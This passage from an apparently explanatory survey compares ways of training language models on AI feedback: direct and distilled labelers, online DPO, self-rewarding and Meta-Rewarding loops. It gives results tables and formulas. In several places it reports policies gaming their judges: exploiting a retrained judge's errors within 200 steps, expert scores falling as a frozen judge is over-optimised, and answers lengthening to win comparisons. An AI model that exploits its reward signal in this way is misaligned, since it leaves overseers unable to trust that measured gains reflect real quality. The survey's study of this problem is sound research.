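| Llama-3-8B | 61.2% | 61.0% | 70.2% | 66.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.9% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.9% | 67.4% | 70.7% | 66.7% |

Scores did better in every case, although the difference was negligible for Llama-3-8B on summaries. One likely reason is that each answer is scored alone, so position bias cannot arise. PaLM 2 XS had a strong position bias, so it had a lot to gain from scoring. However, the benefit may be smaller for Lee and colleagues' procedure than the table suggests. For the table, He and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the choices in the two orders, whereas Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities before making a choice, which can recover a preference even when the two choices conflict.

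Better agreement did not consistently lead to a better policy. He et al. trained Qwen2-7B with live feedback from Qwen2-72B, a model ten times larger, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models with the starting model. Online DPO, which used pairwise choices, won 78% of comparisons on summaries and 90% on helpfulness. RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses scores, won 80% and 88%. PPO, which used the same kind of scores, won only 66% and 73%. The training algorithm thus made a bigger difference than the switch from pairwise choices to scores.

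Scores did have two practical advantages in these experiments. Score-based reinforcement learning needed a fifth to a third as many labels, and RLOO's answers on the helpfulness task averaged 379 characters, compared with 654 for online DPO. The method proposed by He and colleagues fine-tunes the policy on its own answers, giving more weight to those with better scores. It won 98% of comparisons on summaries and 93% on helpfulness, but its summaries were about 50% longer than RLOO's, which may have influenced the grader.

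### Fresh pairwise labels at every step

The online DPO method of Guo and colleagues is an intermediate design. It removes the reward model but keeps pairwise choices, which the labeler makes between fresh answers at every step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives its objective, which in the notation used earlier is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{online}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,(y^{+},y^{-})\sim\pi_{\theta^-}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y^{+}) - h_\theta(x,y^{-})]\big)\Big]$$

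This is the ordinary DPO loss except for the source of the pairs. $\pi_{\theta^-}$ is the current policy, with its parameters held constant while it generates the answers. The update ignores how changing the parameters would affect which answers the policy generates or how the labeler judges them. The updated policy then generates the next pair.

With PaLM 2 L as the labeler, online DPO kept improving at summarization, while offline DPO on existing human preferences began to overfit around training step 3,500. In a four-way comparison, human raters preferred the online DPO summary 58% of the time. They preferred each of the summaries from offline DPO, RLHF and distilled AI feedback 3% to 7% of the time, and judged the remaining comparisons ties.

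The researchers also tested how much the live labeler contributed by training another policy with online DPO on labels from the distilled baseline's reward model. This policy did better than the distilled baseline, which suggests that the training algorithm accounted for part of the improvement. But it won less than 30% of the time against the policy trained with live labels from PaLM 2 L, with Gemini Pro as the judge. Both policies used pairwise labels on fresh answers, so label format cannot explain this gap.

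Staleness is a plausible explanation, but the reward model's size could be another. Guo and colleagues followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, which used an XS reward model. If theirs was also XS, it was much smaller than the L labeler and may have been unable to reproduce all of L's judgments. Using XS for both the live labeler and the reward model would be a cleaner test of staleness.

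Live labels did not make up for a weak labeler. The figures below compare online DPO on summaries with distilled feedback from PaLM 2 L, again with Gemini Pro as the grader.

| Live labeler for the XS policy | Win rate over distilled feedback from PaLM 2 L |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 41.3% |
| PaLM 2 S | 52.5% |
| PaLM 2 L | 82.4% |

This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results, where direct scores from XS did at least as well against the baseline as distilled labels from L. XS's strong position bias may have affected its pairwise choices, a problem that scoring one response at a time would avoid. The experiments also used different training algorithms and graders, so label format may not fully explain the difference.

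The result for small labelers also depends on the task. On helpfulness, a PaLM 2 S policy trained on live labels from the smaller XS beat offline DPO on human preferences 59.4% of the time. On summaries, an XS policy with the same labeler lost to offline DPO in most comparisons.

A live labeler is also easier to redirect than a reward model, which needs new labels and retraining. Guo and colleagues asked PaLM 2 L to prefer helpful answers that were either short or very short. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 with the "short" instruction and about 40 with "very short". Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, respectively, but even the very short answers scored slightly above the baseline's 3.19.

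### How long a direct score remains useful

A frozen direct labeler can also become unreliable during training, as Ye and Benton (2026) show in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained two models, each with a copy of itself as the judge. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for human experts and graded the results.

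Training directly on the expert's scores raised the expert's ratings by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. With the policy's own starting model as the judge, the gains were about 3 and 7 points, or 8% and 39% as large. In both cases, the expert's ratings rose, then fell within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and reported the best checkpoint before the decline, which the judge's own scores would not have identified.

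They give an approximate formula for why a weak judge can help at first:

$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)\,A_{\mathrm{judge}}(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the change in the average expert score after a small update, $\eta$ is the size of the update, $R_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the expert's score for an answer, and $A_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is the judge's score minus its average for that prompt. If the judge and the expert tend to give higher scores to the same answers, training on the judge's scores should raise the expert's scores too. In the experiments, their agreement fell as the policy trained. The formula is only a rough guide, since the expert's scores sometimes fell while agreement was still positive.

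Removing the reward model avoids one cause of staleness, but the policy can still drift toward answers that a frozen labeler overrates. Lee and colleagues may have seen less of this drift because they stopped after eight epochs and used outside judgments to select a checkpoint. Their tasks may also have been easier to judge than creative writing and research planning.

Ye and Benton then retrained the judge on the expert's assessments of fresh answers, and compared two kinds of judge built from Qwen3-8B. One learned to write an assessment before giving a score, and it recovered the full gain from training directly on the expert's scores. The other learned from the same amount of data but only output a number, like a conventional reward model. The policy began to exploit this judge's errors within 200 steps after every update. Since fresh data alone did not prevent this, the information lost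 when a judge learns only a number may matter as well as staleness. However, the labels came from a much stronger model, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice.

Direct and distilled feedback now overlap in these trained judges, which learn from preference pairs as a reward model does but can judge outputs directly during policy training. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant way to train a judge is reinforcement learning on preference pairs with known labels. The judge writes a response and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label. Such training can help the policy. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), DPO on pairs selected by a trained 32-billion-parameter judge gave better results than DPO on pairs selected by GPT-4o.

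### Cost

With distilled feedback, the labeler does all its labeling before reinforcement learning begins. For Lee and colleagues' summarization task, it compared about 92,000 pairs in both orders, making about 184,000 comparisons, and wrote an explanation for each. The researchers then trained a reward model on the labels for two or three epochs.

Direct scoring skips both steps but needs a labeler call for every answer the policy writes. The Reddit dataset has about 123,000 posts, with 5% held out, and reinforcement learning ran for eight epochs. At one summary per post in each epoch, that is about 935,000 calls.

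A reward model would have to score the same 935,000 summaries as the direct labeler. Both were XS models, so each score should take about the same compute, apart from the extra instruction that the labeler reads. Direct scoring with a same-size labeler therefore probably takes less compute overall, because it skips labeling pairs and training a reward model.

Direct scoring compares less favorably with training a reward model when the labeler is larger. PaLM 2 L would have to score 935,000 summaries, whereas distilled feedback would need only 184,000 comparisons from it and could then use the small reward model during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues chose XS for direct scoring to save computation. Online DPO requires a similar amount of labeler computation per answer, since it calls the labeler twice for each pair of answers, once in each order.

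Judges that write out their reasoning use more compute because they generate a whole text for each score. In experiments that improved the judge by changing its prompt, Ye and Benton averaged six such assessments of every story from Qwen3-8B and three of every plan from Haiku 4.5.

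## One model as both writer and judge in repeated rounds

The PaLM 2 XS labeler stayed frozen while the policy trained, so its judgment could not improve. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University let the judge change too. They trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, both to write answers and to score them, and after each round the newly trained version took over both tasks. Judging an answer is itself an instruction-following task, so they expected a model that follows instructions better to judge better too, and to produce better labels for the next round.

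### Preparing the model for both tasks

Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 highly ranked English prompt-and-answer pairs from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Their supervised baseline is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on these pairs alone.

The researchers also needed examples of judging. Open Assistant has several human-ranked answers to many prompts, but no written assessments of them. They had the supervised baseline write a short assessment and a score for each answer, and kept the results only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Many of the scores were 4 out of 5, so they discarded some of those to balance the set. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

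The experiment then produced this sequence of models:

| Model | Starting point | Training | Source of the preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | Pretrained Llama 2 70B | None | None |
| $M_1$ | $M_0$ | Fine-tuning on the answer and judging examples | None |
| $M_2$ | $M_1$ | DPO on 3,964 pairs | $M_1$ |
| $M_3$ | $M_2$ | DPO on 6,942 pairs | $M_2$ |

The first of the paper's three iterations was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Only the two rounds that produced $M_2$ and $M_3$ used labels from the model itself.

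### One round, step by step

Each round starts with prompts that did not appear in earlier rounds. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that Meta had already trained as an assistant, reads eight example prompts and writes more like them. Filters remove prompts that are too similar to existing ones, have an unsuitable length or contain certain keywords.

The current policy writes four answers to each prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers differ. The same model then scores each answer with a rubric that adds up to five points, one for each of these conditions:

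1. The answer is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It covers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It reads as the work of an AI assistant and is direct, comprehensive and well organized.
5. It fits the question extremely well, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The model justifies its score in up to 100 words before giving it. Because the model samples its judgments too, the same answer can get a 3 one time and a 4 the next. The researchers therefore collect three judgments of each answer and average the scores. The following invented scores show how these averages lead to a preference pair.

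| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | Chosen |
| B | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | None |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |
| D | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | Rejected |

The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair. DPO then trains the policy on all the pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round. Averaging three whole-number scores distinguishes answers more finely than a single score does, much as Lee and colleagues' probability-weighted average of ten possible scores did.

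Even so, the model often has to choose between very similar answers. In one example pair from Yuan and colleagues, both answers to a question about smartphone photography give the same eight tips, with two in a different order. The chosen answer recommends some editing apps by name and adds a closing paragraph, but it is hard to say which answer is more useful.

The first self-labeled round used about 5,000 prompts and the next about 15,000. With four answers per prompt and three judgments per answer, the two rounds required about 60,000 and 180,000 judgments. About 79% of the prompts produced a usable pair in the first of these rounds, but only about 46% did in the next. The researchers do not explain the drop. $M_2$ may have given all four answers the same score more often, which would mean that it was worse at distinguishing between its own answers.

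The wording of the human-written rubric greatly affected how well the same model judged answers. Yuan and colleagues first tried a prompt that described five levels of quality and had the model pick one. With that prompt, the supervised baseline ordered pairs of answers as humans did only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the additive rubric, and its scores were negatively correlated with the human rankings.

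### How the answers changed

GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 256 test prompts. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ against supervised baseline | 30.5% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| $M_2$ against supervised baseline | 49.2% | 14.5% | 36.3% |
| $M_3$ against supervised baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% |
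| $M_2$ against $M_1$ | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% |
| $M_3$ against $M_2$ | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |

$M_1$ and the supervised baseline were practically tied, so learning to judge did not by itself produce answers that GPT-4 preferred. Gains appeared only with training on the self-labeled pairs.

On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for $M_1$ to 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$. $M_3$ scored higher than several commercial models from 2023, including Claude 2 at 17.19% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 15.76%. These win rates are not corrected for length.

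The July 2024 version of the paper adds another self-labeled round, which brought the win rate to 22.97%. The three self-labeled rounds added 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 percentage points, and Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to stop eventually. Most of their other tests go only as far as $M_3$.

Three of the researchers also compared each model's answers with the supervised baseline's on 50 of the test prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The majority decided each comparison. Later models had a larger advantage over the baseline, which agrees with GPT-4's judgments. This is useful support, but with 50 prompts a measured win share has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points, and the judges had developed the method themselves.

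The improvement was uneven across subjects. On AlpacaEval 2, the method helped in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. From $M_1$ to $M_3$, the average MT-Bench score for writing, role-play, humanities, science and information extraction rose from 8.55 to 9.10, while the average for mathematics, code and reasoning rose less, from 3.83 to 4.17. On the reasoning questions, $M_3$ scored 4.80, below the supervised baseline's 5.30, although MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category.

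Tests with known answers are harder to influence through style or length. Here the self-labeled rounds mostly lowered the scores.

| Test | Supervised baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
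| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

Scores fell from $M_1$ to $M_3$ on seven of the nine tests in the paper. Yuan and colleagues describe the results as roughly similar to the baselines, and note that the Open Assistant prompts have little to do with the skills these tests measure. They also point out that in several of the tests, including ARC-Challenge, researchers only check which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability. The model does not write an answer, so its score may be a weak measure of its writing quality.

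That explanation does not cover GSM8K, where the model must produce the correct number. $M_3$ still scored higher than the supervised baseline, but only because $M_1$ had gained almost ten points from the judging examples. About a quarter of that gain was then lost in the self-labeled rounds. The researchers conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. The test results are consistent with this conclusion, since nothing in the loop supplies new facts or checks calculations.

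### Where the judge's improvement came from

Yuan and colleagues tested each model as a judge by having it score answers from the 541 held-out examples and counting how often it ranked a pair in the same order as humans did.

| Model | Pairs in the human order | Change | What the model had newly learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 65.1% | | Example answers |
| $M_1$ | 78.7% | +13.6 | Judging examples selected with human rankings |
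| $M_2$ | 80.4% | +1.7 | Pairs labeled by $M_1$ |
| $M_3$ | 81.7% | +1.3 | Pairs labeled by $M_2$ |

Human rankings therefore account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points of improvement. The self-labeled rounds added the other 3.0 points even though neither included new judging examples, but this gain is small for a test of this size. If each of the 541 examples is one answer, the test has roughly 500 pairs, and an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Other measures are mixed. The correlation with human rankings rose in both rounds, from 0.279 to 0.331 and then 0.349. The share of prompts on which the model reproduced the full human ranking did not change from $M_2$ to $M_3$, and answers to which $M_3$ gave a perfect score were slightly less often the humans' favorite than those to which $M_2$ did.

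The researchers suggest that the judge improved because the model became generally better at following instructions. Their experiment does not test whether this better judgment led to better answers. One could test this by training a second version of $M_3$ on the same prompts and the same answers from $M_2$, but with labels from a frozen $M_1$. If it performed as well as the real $M_3$, the change in the judge would have contributed nothing. Without this control, the gain from $M_2$ to $M_3$ could come simply from more training on new pairs, and this round had 75% more of them than the previous one.

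Another experiment shows how much the loop relied on the human rankings. Yuan and colleagues repeated it without the judging examples, so the supervised baseline scored its own answers using only the rubric. It did not always give a score in the required format, and when it did, the scores usually converged on 4. Most prompts therefore produced no usable pair, leaving only 541 and 429 pairs for the two rounds. The models still improved on the supervised baseline in both rounds, but they were far behind $M_2$ and $M_3$. So a model can get some benefit from judging itself without being trained as a judge. It is unclear whether $M_2$ and $M_3$ did better because their labels were more accurate or just because they had many more of them.

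The rejected answers also mattered. In a variant without preference pairs, the researchers fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that the model had given a perfect score. The resulting model roughly matched the supervised baseline, with 29% wins and 30% losses, and no other setting they tried for this variant did better. A perfect score may have been too weak a filter for imitation to help, whereas a preference pair at least shows the model a difference between two of its own answers.

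### Longer answers and outside help

The average length of answers on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 characters for $M_1$ to 1,552 for $M_2$ and 2,552 for $M_3$, a 2.3-fold increase overall. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the comparisons. The effect could be large, since Dubois and colleagues substantially raised a model's raw win rate just by asking for detailed answers. Without length-controlled win rates for the three models, the published figures don't show how much of the rise in win rate from 9.94% to 20.44% reflects better content.

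The rubric may have encouraged the growth in length. It gives points for covering more of the question and for being comprehensive, and only the last point depends on leaving out superfluous material. If $M_1$ scored longer answers slightly higher, $M_2$ would have learned to write longer answers and would then have chosen the longest of those. The small human evaluation does not rule this out, since people also tend to favor longer answers. Later work addressed length, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which also trains the model's judging, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

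Other language models also played a part in the original experiment:

- **GPT-4** graded the head-to-head comparisons, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and may share biases with the judge inside the loop.
- **Llama 2-Chat 70B** wrote the new prompts. It had learned from more than a million human annotations, and its choice of prompts influenced what the policy practiced.
- **Claude 2** helped decide when to stop training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint.

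The prompt writer is probably the easiest of these to replace. In a separate check, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ all succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts to write new prompts, although $M_2$ and $M_3$ tended to go on and answer them. The researchers did not train on these prompts. Claude 2's role matters more for the question of whether a model can improve on its own. It never labeled a training pair, but it could reject a checkpoint that the policy's own judge would have rated highly. Lee and colleagues also relied on outside judgment to select a policy, so neither experiment shows how training would have gone without an outside check.

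Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one model in one setting for a few rounds, and they say that longer answers and the use of language models for both training and evaluation need closer study. They also leave open whether the policy can learn to exploit its own judge. Their rubric has no safety criterion, and they did not evaluate safety.

### Judging single steps in mathematics

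Scoring a whole answer against a rubric works poorly for mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil an otherwise convincing solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model compare single steps instead. They first tested both kinds of judgment with GPT-4o. Its agreement with humans was 0.88 when it compared two possible next steps and 0.32 when it scored complete solutions. It was also more consistent with itself when comparing steps (0.84 against 0.72). The gap in agreement probably overstates the benefit of comparing steps, because a judge can match a human's choice between two options half the time by guessing, while a human's exact score is much harder to guess.

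The policies were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, open models from 2024 that specialize in mathematics. Like Llama 2 70B, they first needed examples of both writing and judging. For the writing examples, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, divided 28,889 existing solutions into numbered steps. For the judging examples, the researchers trained another model on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments, to recognize good and bad steps, and used it to find pairs of better and worse steps. They then had o1 compare the steps in each pair in both orders and explain its choice. They kept a pair only if o1 chose the same step both times and agreed with the trained model, which left about 4,200 examples.

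After that, the policy worked alone. At each point in a solution, it writes six candidates for the next step and compares them with one another. The score of a candidate is the number of comparisons it wins:

$$\mathrm{Score}(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} O(s_i, s_j \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the problem and the steps accepted so far, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are two candidates, and $O$ is 1 if the model judges $s_i$ to be better and 0 otherwise. With six candidates, scores range from 0 to 5. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the best becomes the next step of the solution. If all candidates have the same score, the model goes back and replaces the previous step. The policy then trains on the pairs with the usual DPO loss, applied to single steps instead of complete answers. Both steps in a pair continue the same partial solution, so the loss depends only on where they differ.

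The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. Zhang and colleagues ran the original method alongside their own, using Yuan and colleagues' rubric to score complete solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. $M_1$ is again the model before any self-labeled round.

| Model and method | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, complete solutions | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
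| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, complete solutions | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Judging single steps raised scores by 4.4 and 4.7 points over three rounds. The original method gained 1.2 points with the smaller model and lost 1.3 with the larger one. For comparison, GPT-4o averaged 56.3%.

These averages depend heavily on two small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, yet each has the same weight as benchmarks with many more. After training on single steps, the 72B model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems, which account for about four-fifths of its average gain. On the other four benchmarks, the 72B model gained 1.3 points on average and the 7B model gained 2.6. With the original method, they gained 0.2 and 0.9 points on the same four, so the 72B model's apparent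 decline under that method also comes from a few competition problems. Training on single steps still did better at both sizes, but by a smaller margin than in the overall averages.

The judge's accuracy hardly changed during the self-labeled rounds. On 500 held-out pairs of steps, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 57.2% before training to 92.8% for $M_1$, and was 92.2% for $M_4$. The 72B model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 95.6% and ended at 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues see a pattern of decline and recovery in between, but the 72B model's changes from one round to the next were at most three pairs. All of the lasting improvement in judging came from the examples prepared with o1 and PRM800K. The policies still kept improving, so a self-rewarding loop can produce gains for a few rounds even if the judge does not improve.

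Another result supports the idea that the policy was learning to use an ability it already had. When the 72B version of $M_1$ wrote six candidates for each step of a test problem and kept the one it judged best, its average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 58.2% without further training. It could therefore recognize better steps than it would normally write. $M_4$ reached 60.6% without this selection and 62.4% with it.

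Length is less of a concern here than in the Llama 2 experiment, because the benchmarks check the final answer against a known solution. The solutions also grew little. On the MATH benchmark, the 72B model's average number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average step length rose from 61 to 97, which suggests that full solutions became only about 4% longer.

Zhang and colleagues note that their results depend on how well the first fine-tuning prepares the model, and that they ran no rounds beyond $M_4$. The rounds needed no outside labels, but o1, a stronger model than either policy, had helped teach the judge. Their experiment therefore tests whether a well-prepared judge can improve the policy it shares a model with, but does not show that the model could have become such a judge by itself.

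### Other ways for a model to label its own answers

Later work kept the basic loop but changed the source of the labels. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares the written rubric score with DPO's implicit reward over three rounds. The implicit reward comes from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to an answer, so it can label a pair without a written judgment. The two scores may rank the same answers differently, and the paper's method trains the model to make them agree.

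*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the current policy score answers from its starting version along with its own, so that the rejected answers don't become too similar to the chosen ones, as they did in the photography example. In the algorithm that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes mathematically, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, rather than a judgment the model writes. Training therefore makes answers that were already likely even more likely.

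A recent design combines self-judging with an outside check. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains models that reason about audio, on problems for which the correct answer is known. For each problem, the policy writes $K$ lines of reasoning, and a copy of it compares them in pairs. The total reward is

$$R(s_k) = R_{\mathrm{outcome}}(s_k) + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} r(s_k, s_j)$$

where $s_k$ is one line of reasoning, $R_{\mathrm{outcome}}$ is the reward from checking its final answer, $r(s_k, s_j)$ is the result of comparing it with another, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the model's own judgment.

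Suppose there are five lines of reasoning, a correct answer earns 1 point, a won comparison counts as 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A correct line that wins three of its four comparisons gets 1.15, and a correct line that wins only one gets 1.05. The answer check alone would score them equally, so the model's judgment decides between them. A line with a wrong answer gets at most 0.2, even if it wins every comparison. With a small $\alpha$, a biased judge can affect how the policy reasons, but it cannot give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one.

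## Training the judge along with the policy

In the Llama 2 experiment, both self-labeled rounds trained the model only on pairs of answers, and its accuracy as a judge rose by three percentage points as a side effect. In July 2024, researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University published *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which describes a method that trains the judging too. They argue that if the judge doesn't get better, the policy soon stops improving or learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Their model therefore writes answers, scores them, and also acts as a meta-judge, which reads two judgments of the same answer and decides which is more accurate.

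They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 that Meta had already trained as an assistant. They first fine-tuned it on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had selected with human rankings. The four training rounds that followed used no further human labels.

### One round with three roles

Each round uses 5,000 prompts from a set that Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote for the earlier experiment. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer eleven times with the same five-point rubric as before, which takes up to 385,000 judgments per round. An answer's score is the average of all the valid scores it receives. The researchers chose eleven because, in early tests, more judgments did not bring the scores closer to human judgments.

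The researchers use the scores to choose one pair of answers per prompt, as in ordinary self-rewarding. To get a pair of judgments, they take the answer whose eleven scores vary the most. If the model gives an answer a 3 in some judgments and a 5 in others, some of those judgments must be wrong, and learning to avoid them could make the judge more accurate.

The meta-judge then compares the judgments of this answer two at a time. It is given the question, the answer, the rubric and both judgments, and it explains its choice before naming a winner. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, and it compares each pair in both orders, so one question can require 110 comparisons.

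A meta-judge may favor whichever judgment comes first, or whichever comes second. To offset this, the researchers weight each win by the position of the winner:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1+W_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1+W_2}$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the total numbers of wins in the first and second positions, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the weights of a single win in each position. Suppose the judgment shown first wins 60% of all comparisons. A win in first position then counts 0.4 and a win in second counts 0.6. A judgment that wins in both orders gets 1 point. If the meta-judge picks the first position both times, each judgment gets 0.4 and they tie.

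The next step turns these points into an Elo score for each judgment, a kind of rating best known from chess. The scores are the values of $\varepsilon$ that maximize

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the number of points that judgment $m$ won against judgment $n$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to judgments instead of answers. The judgment with the highest Elo score becomes the chosen one, and the judgment with the lowest becomes the rejected one. Since the meta-judge tends to prefer long judgments, the researchers discard pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeds a length limit.

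DPO can train on these pairs with its usual loss. The prompt is the request to score an answer, and the two judgments replace the two answers. The model trained on both answer pairs and judgment pairs in the first two rounds, then only on answer pairs in the last two. The researchers report that the meta-judge's position bias persisted despite the weighting and hindered further improvement in the third round.

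### Choosing pairs without rewarding length

To keep answers from growing longer each round, as they did in the Llama 2 experiment, the new method changes how it selects answer pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the seven answers to a prompt. A parameter $\rho$ defines a top tier and a bottom tier:

$$S \ge S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}) \quad\text{(top)}, \qquad S \le S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}) \quad\text{(bottom)}$$

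The method treats answers within a tier as about equally good. It uses the shortest answer in the top tier as the chosen answer and the longest in the bottom tier as the rejected one. With scores from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho = 0.4$, the top tier starts at 4.4 and the bottom tier ends at 4.2. The following scores and lengths are invented.

| Answer | Score | Length in characters | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
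| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | None |
| B | 4.7 | 2,300 | None |
| C | 4.5 | 1,700 | Chosen |
| D | 4.3 | 1,500 | None |
| E | 4.2 | 2,400 | Rejected |
| F | 4.0 | 1,900 | None |
| G | 3.8 | 1,600 | None |

Selection by score alone would pair A with G, and the chosen answer would be 1,000 characters longer than the rejected one. With length control, the chosen answer is 700 characters shorter, but the label is less certain because the difference in score falls from 1.0 to 0.3 points. At $\rho = 0.4$, the difference can be as small as a fifth of the full range of scores.

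In the first round, the researchers set $\rho$ to zero and dropped pairs whose chosen answer was longer than 2,500 characters. They used 0.32 in the next two rounds and 0.4 in the last. Answers on AlpacaEval averaged close to 2,000 characters throughout. With $\rho$ at zero in the last round, the average would have been 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

The effect on measured quality is less clear. For ordinary self-rewarding, the researchers tried several settings in the fourth round:

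| $\rho$ in round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |

A stronger setting made answers shorter and cut the raw win rate by four points, while the length-controlled rate hardly changed. This is consistent with longer answers having won partly because of their length. However, the test covers only one round, and answers in the Llama 2 experiment grew longer over several rounds.

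### How much judge training added

The researchers also ran ordinary self-rewarding from the same fine-tuned model, with the same length-control rule, to isolate the effect of the meta-judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Stage | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 22.92% |
| After supervised judge training | 25.47% | 25.47% |
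| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Meta-Rewarding gained 16.5 points in total, or 14.9 from the 24.57% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored in the researchers' own evaluation. Most of this gain does not depend on the meta-judge. After supervised judge training, ordinary self-rewarding gained 10.0 points in four rounds, while Meta-Rewarding gained 14.0. The clearest difference is in the last round, which added 4.0 points for Meta-Rewarding and 0.6 for self-rewarding.

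That difference is hard to interpret. Meta-Rewarding's lead fell from 2.3 points after the second round to 0.6 after the third, then rose to 4.0 after the fourth. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, win rates of this size have a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, and the paper reports one result per method and round. The length-control settings also differed. Self-rewarding used a $\rho$ of zero in the second and third rounds and 0.1 in the fourth, apparently because its answers lengthened less. But widening the tier to a $\rho$ of 0.3 did not close the gap, as the table of settings shows.

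On Arena-Hard, whose prompts are less similar to the training prompts, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%. Supervised judge training raised it to 24.2%, and the four rounds added the other 4.9 points.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.6% | 18.6% to 22.4% |
| After supervised judge training | 24.2% | 22.2% to 26.0% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 27.3% | 25.3% to 29.5% |
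| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 29.1% | 26.8% to 31.2% |

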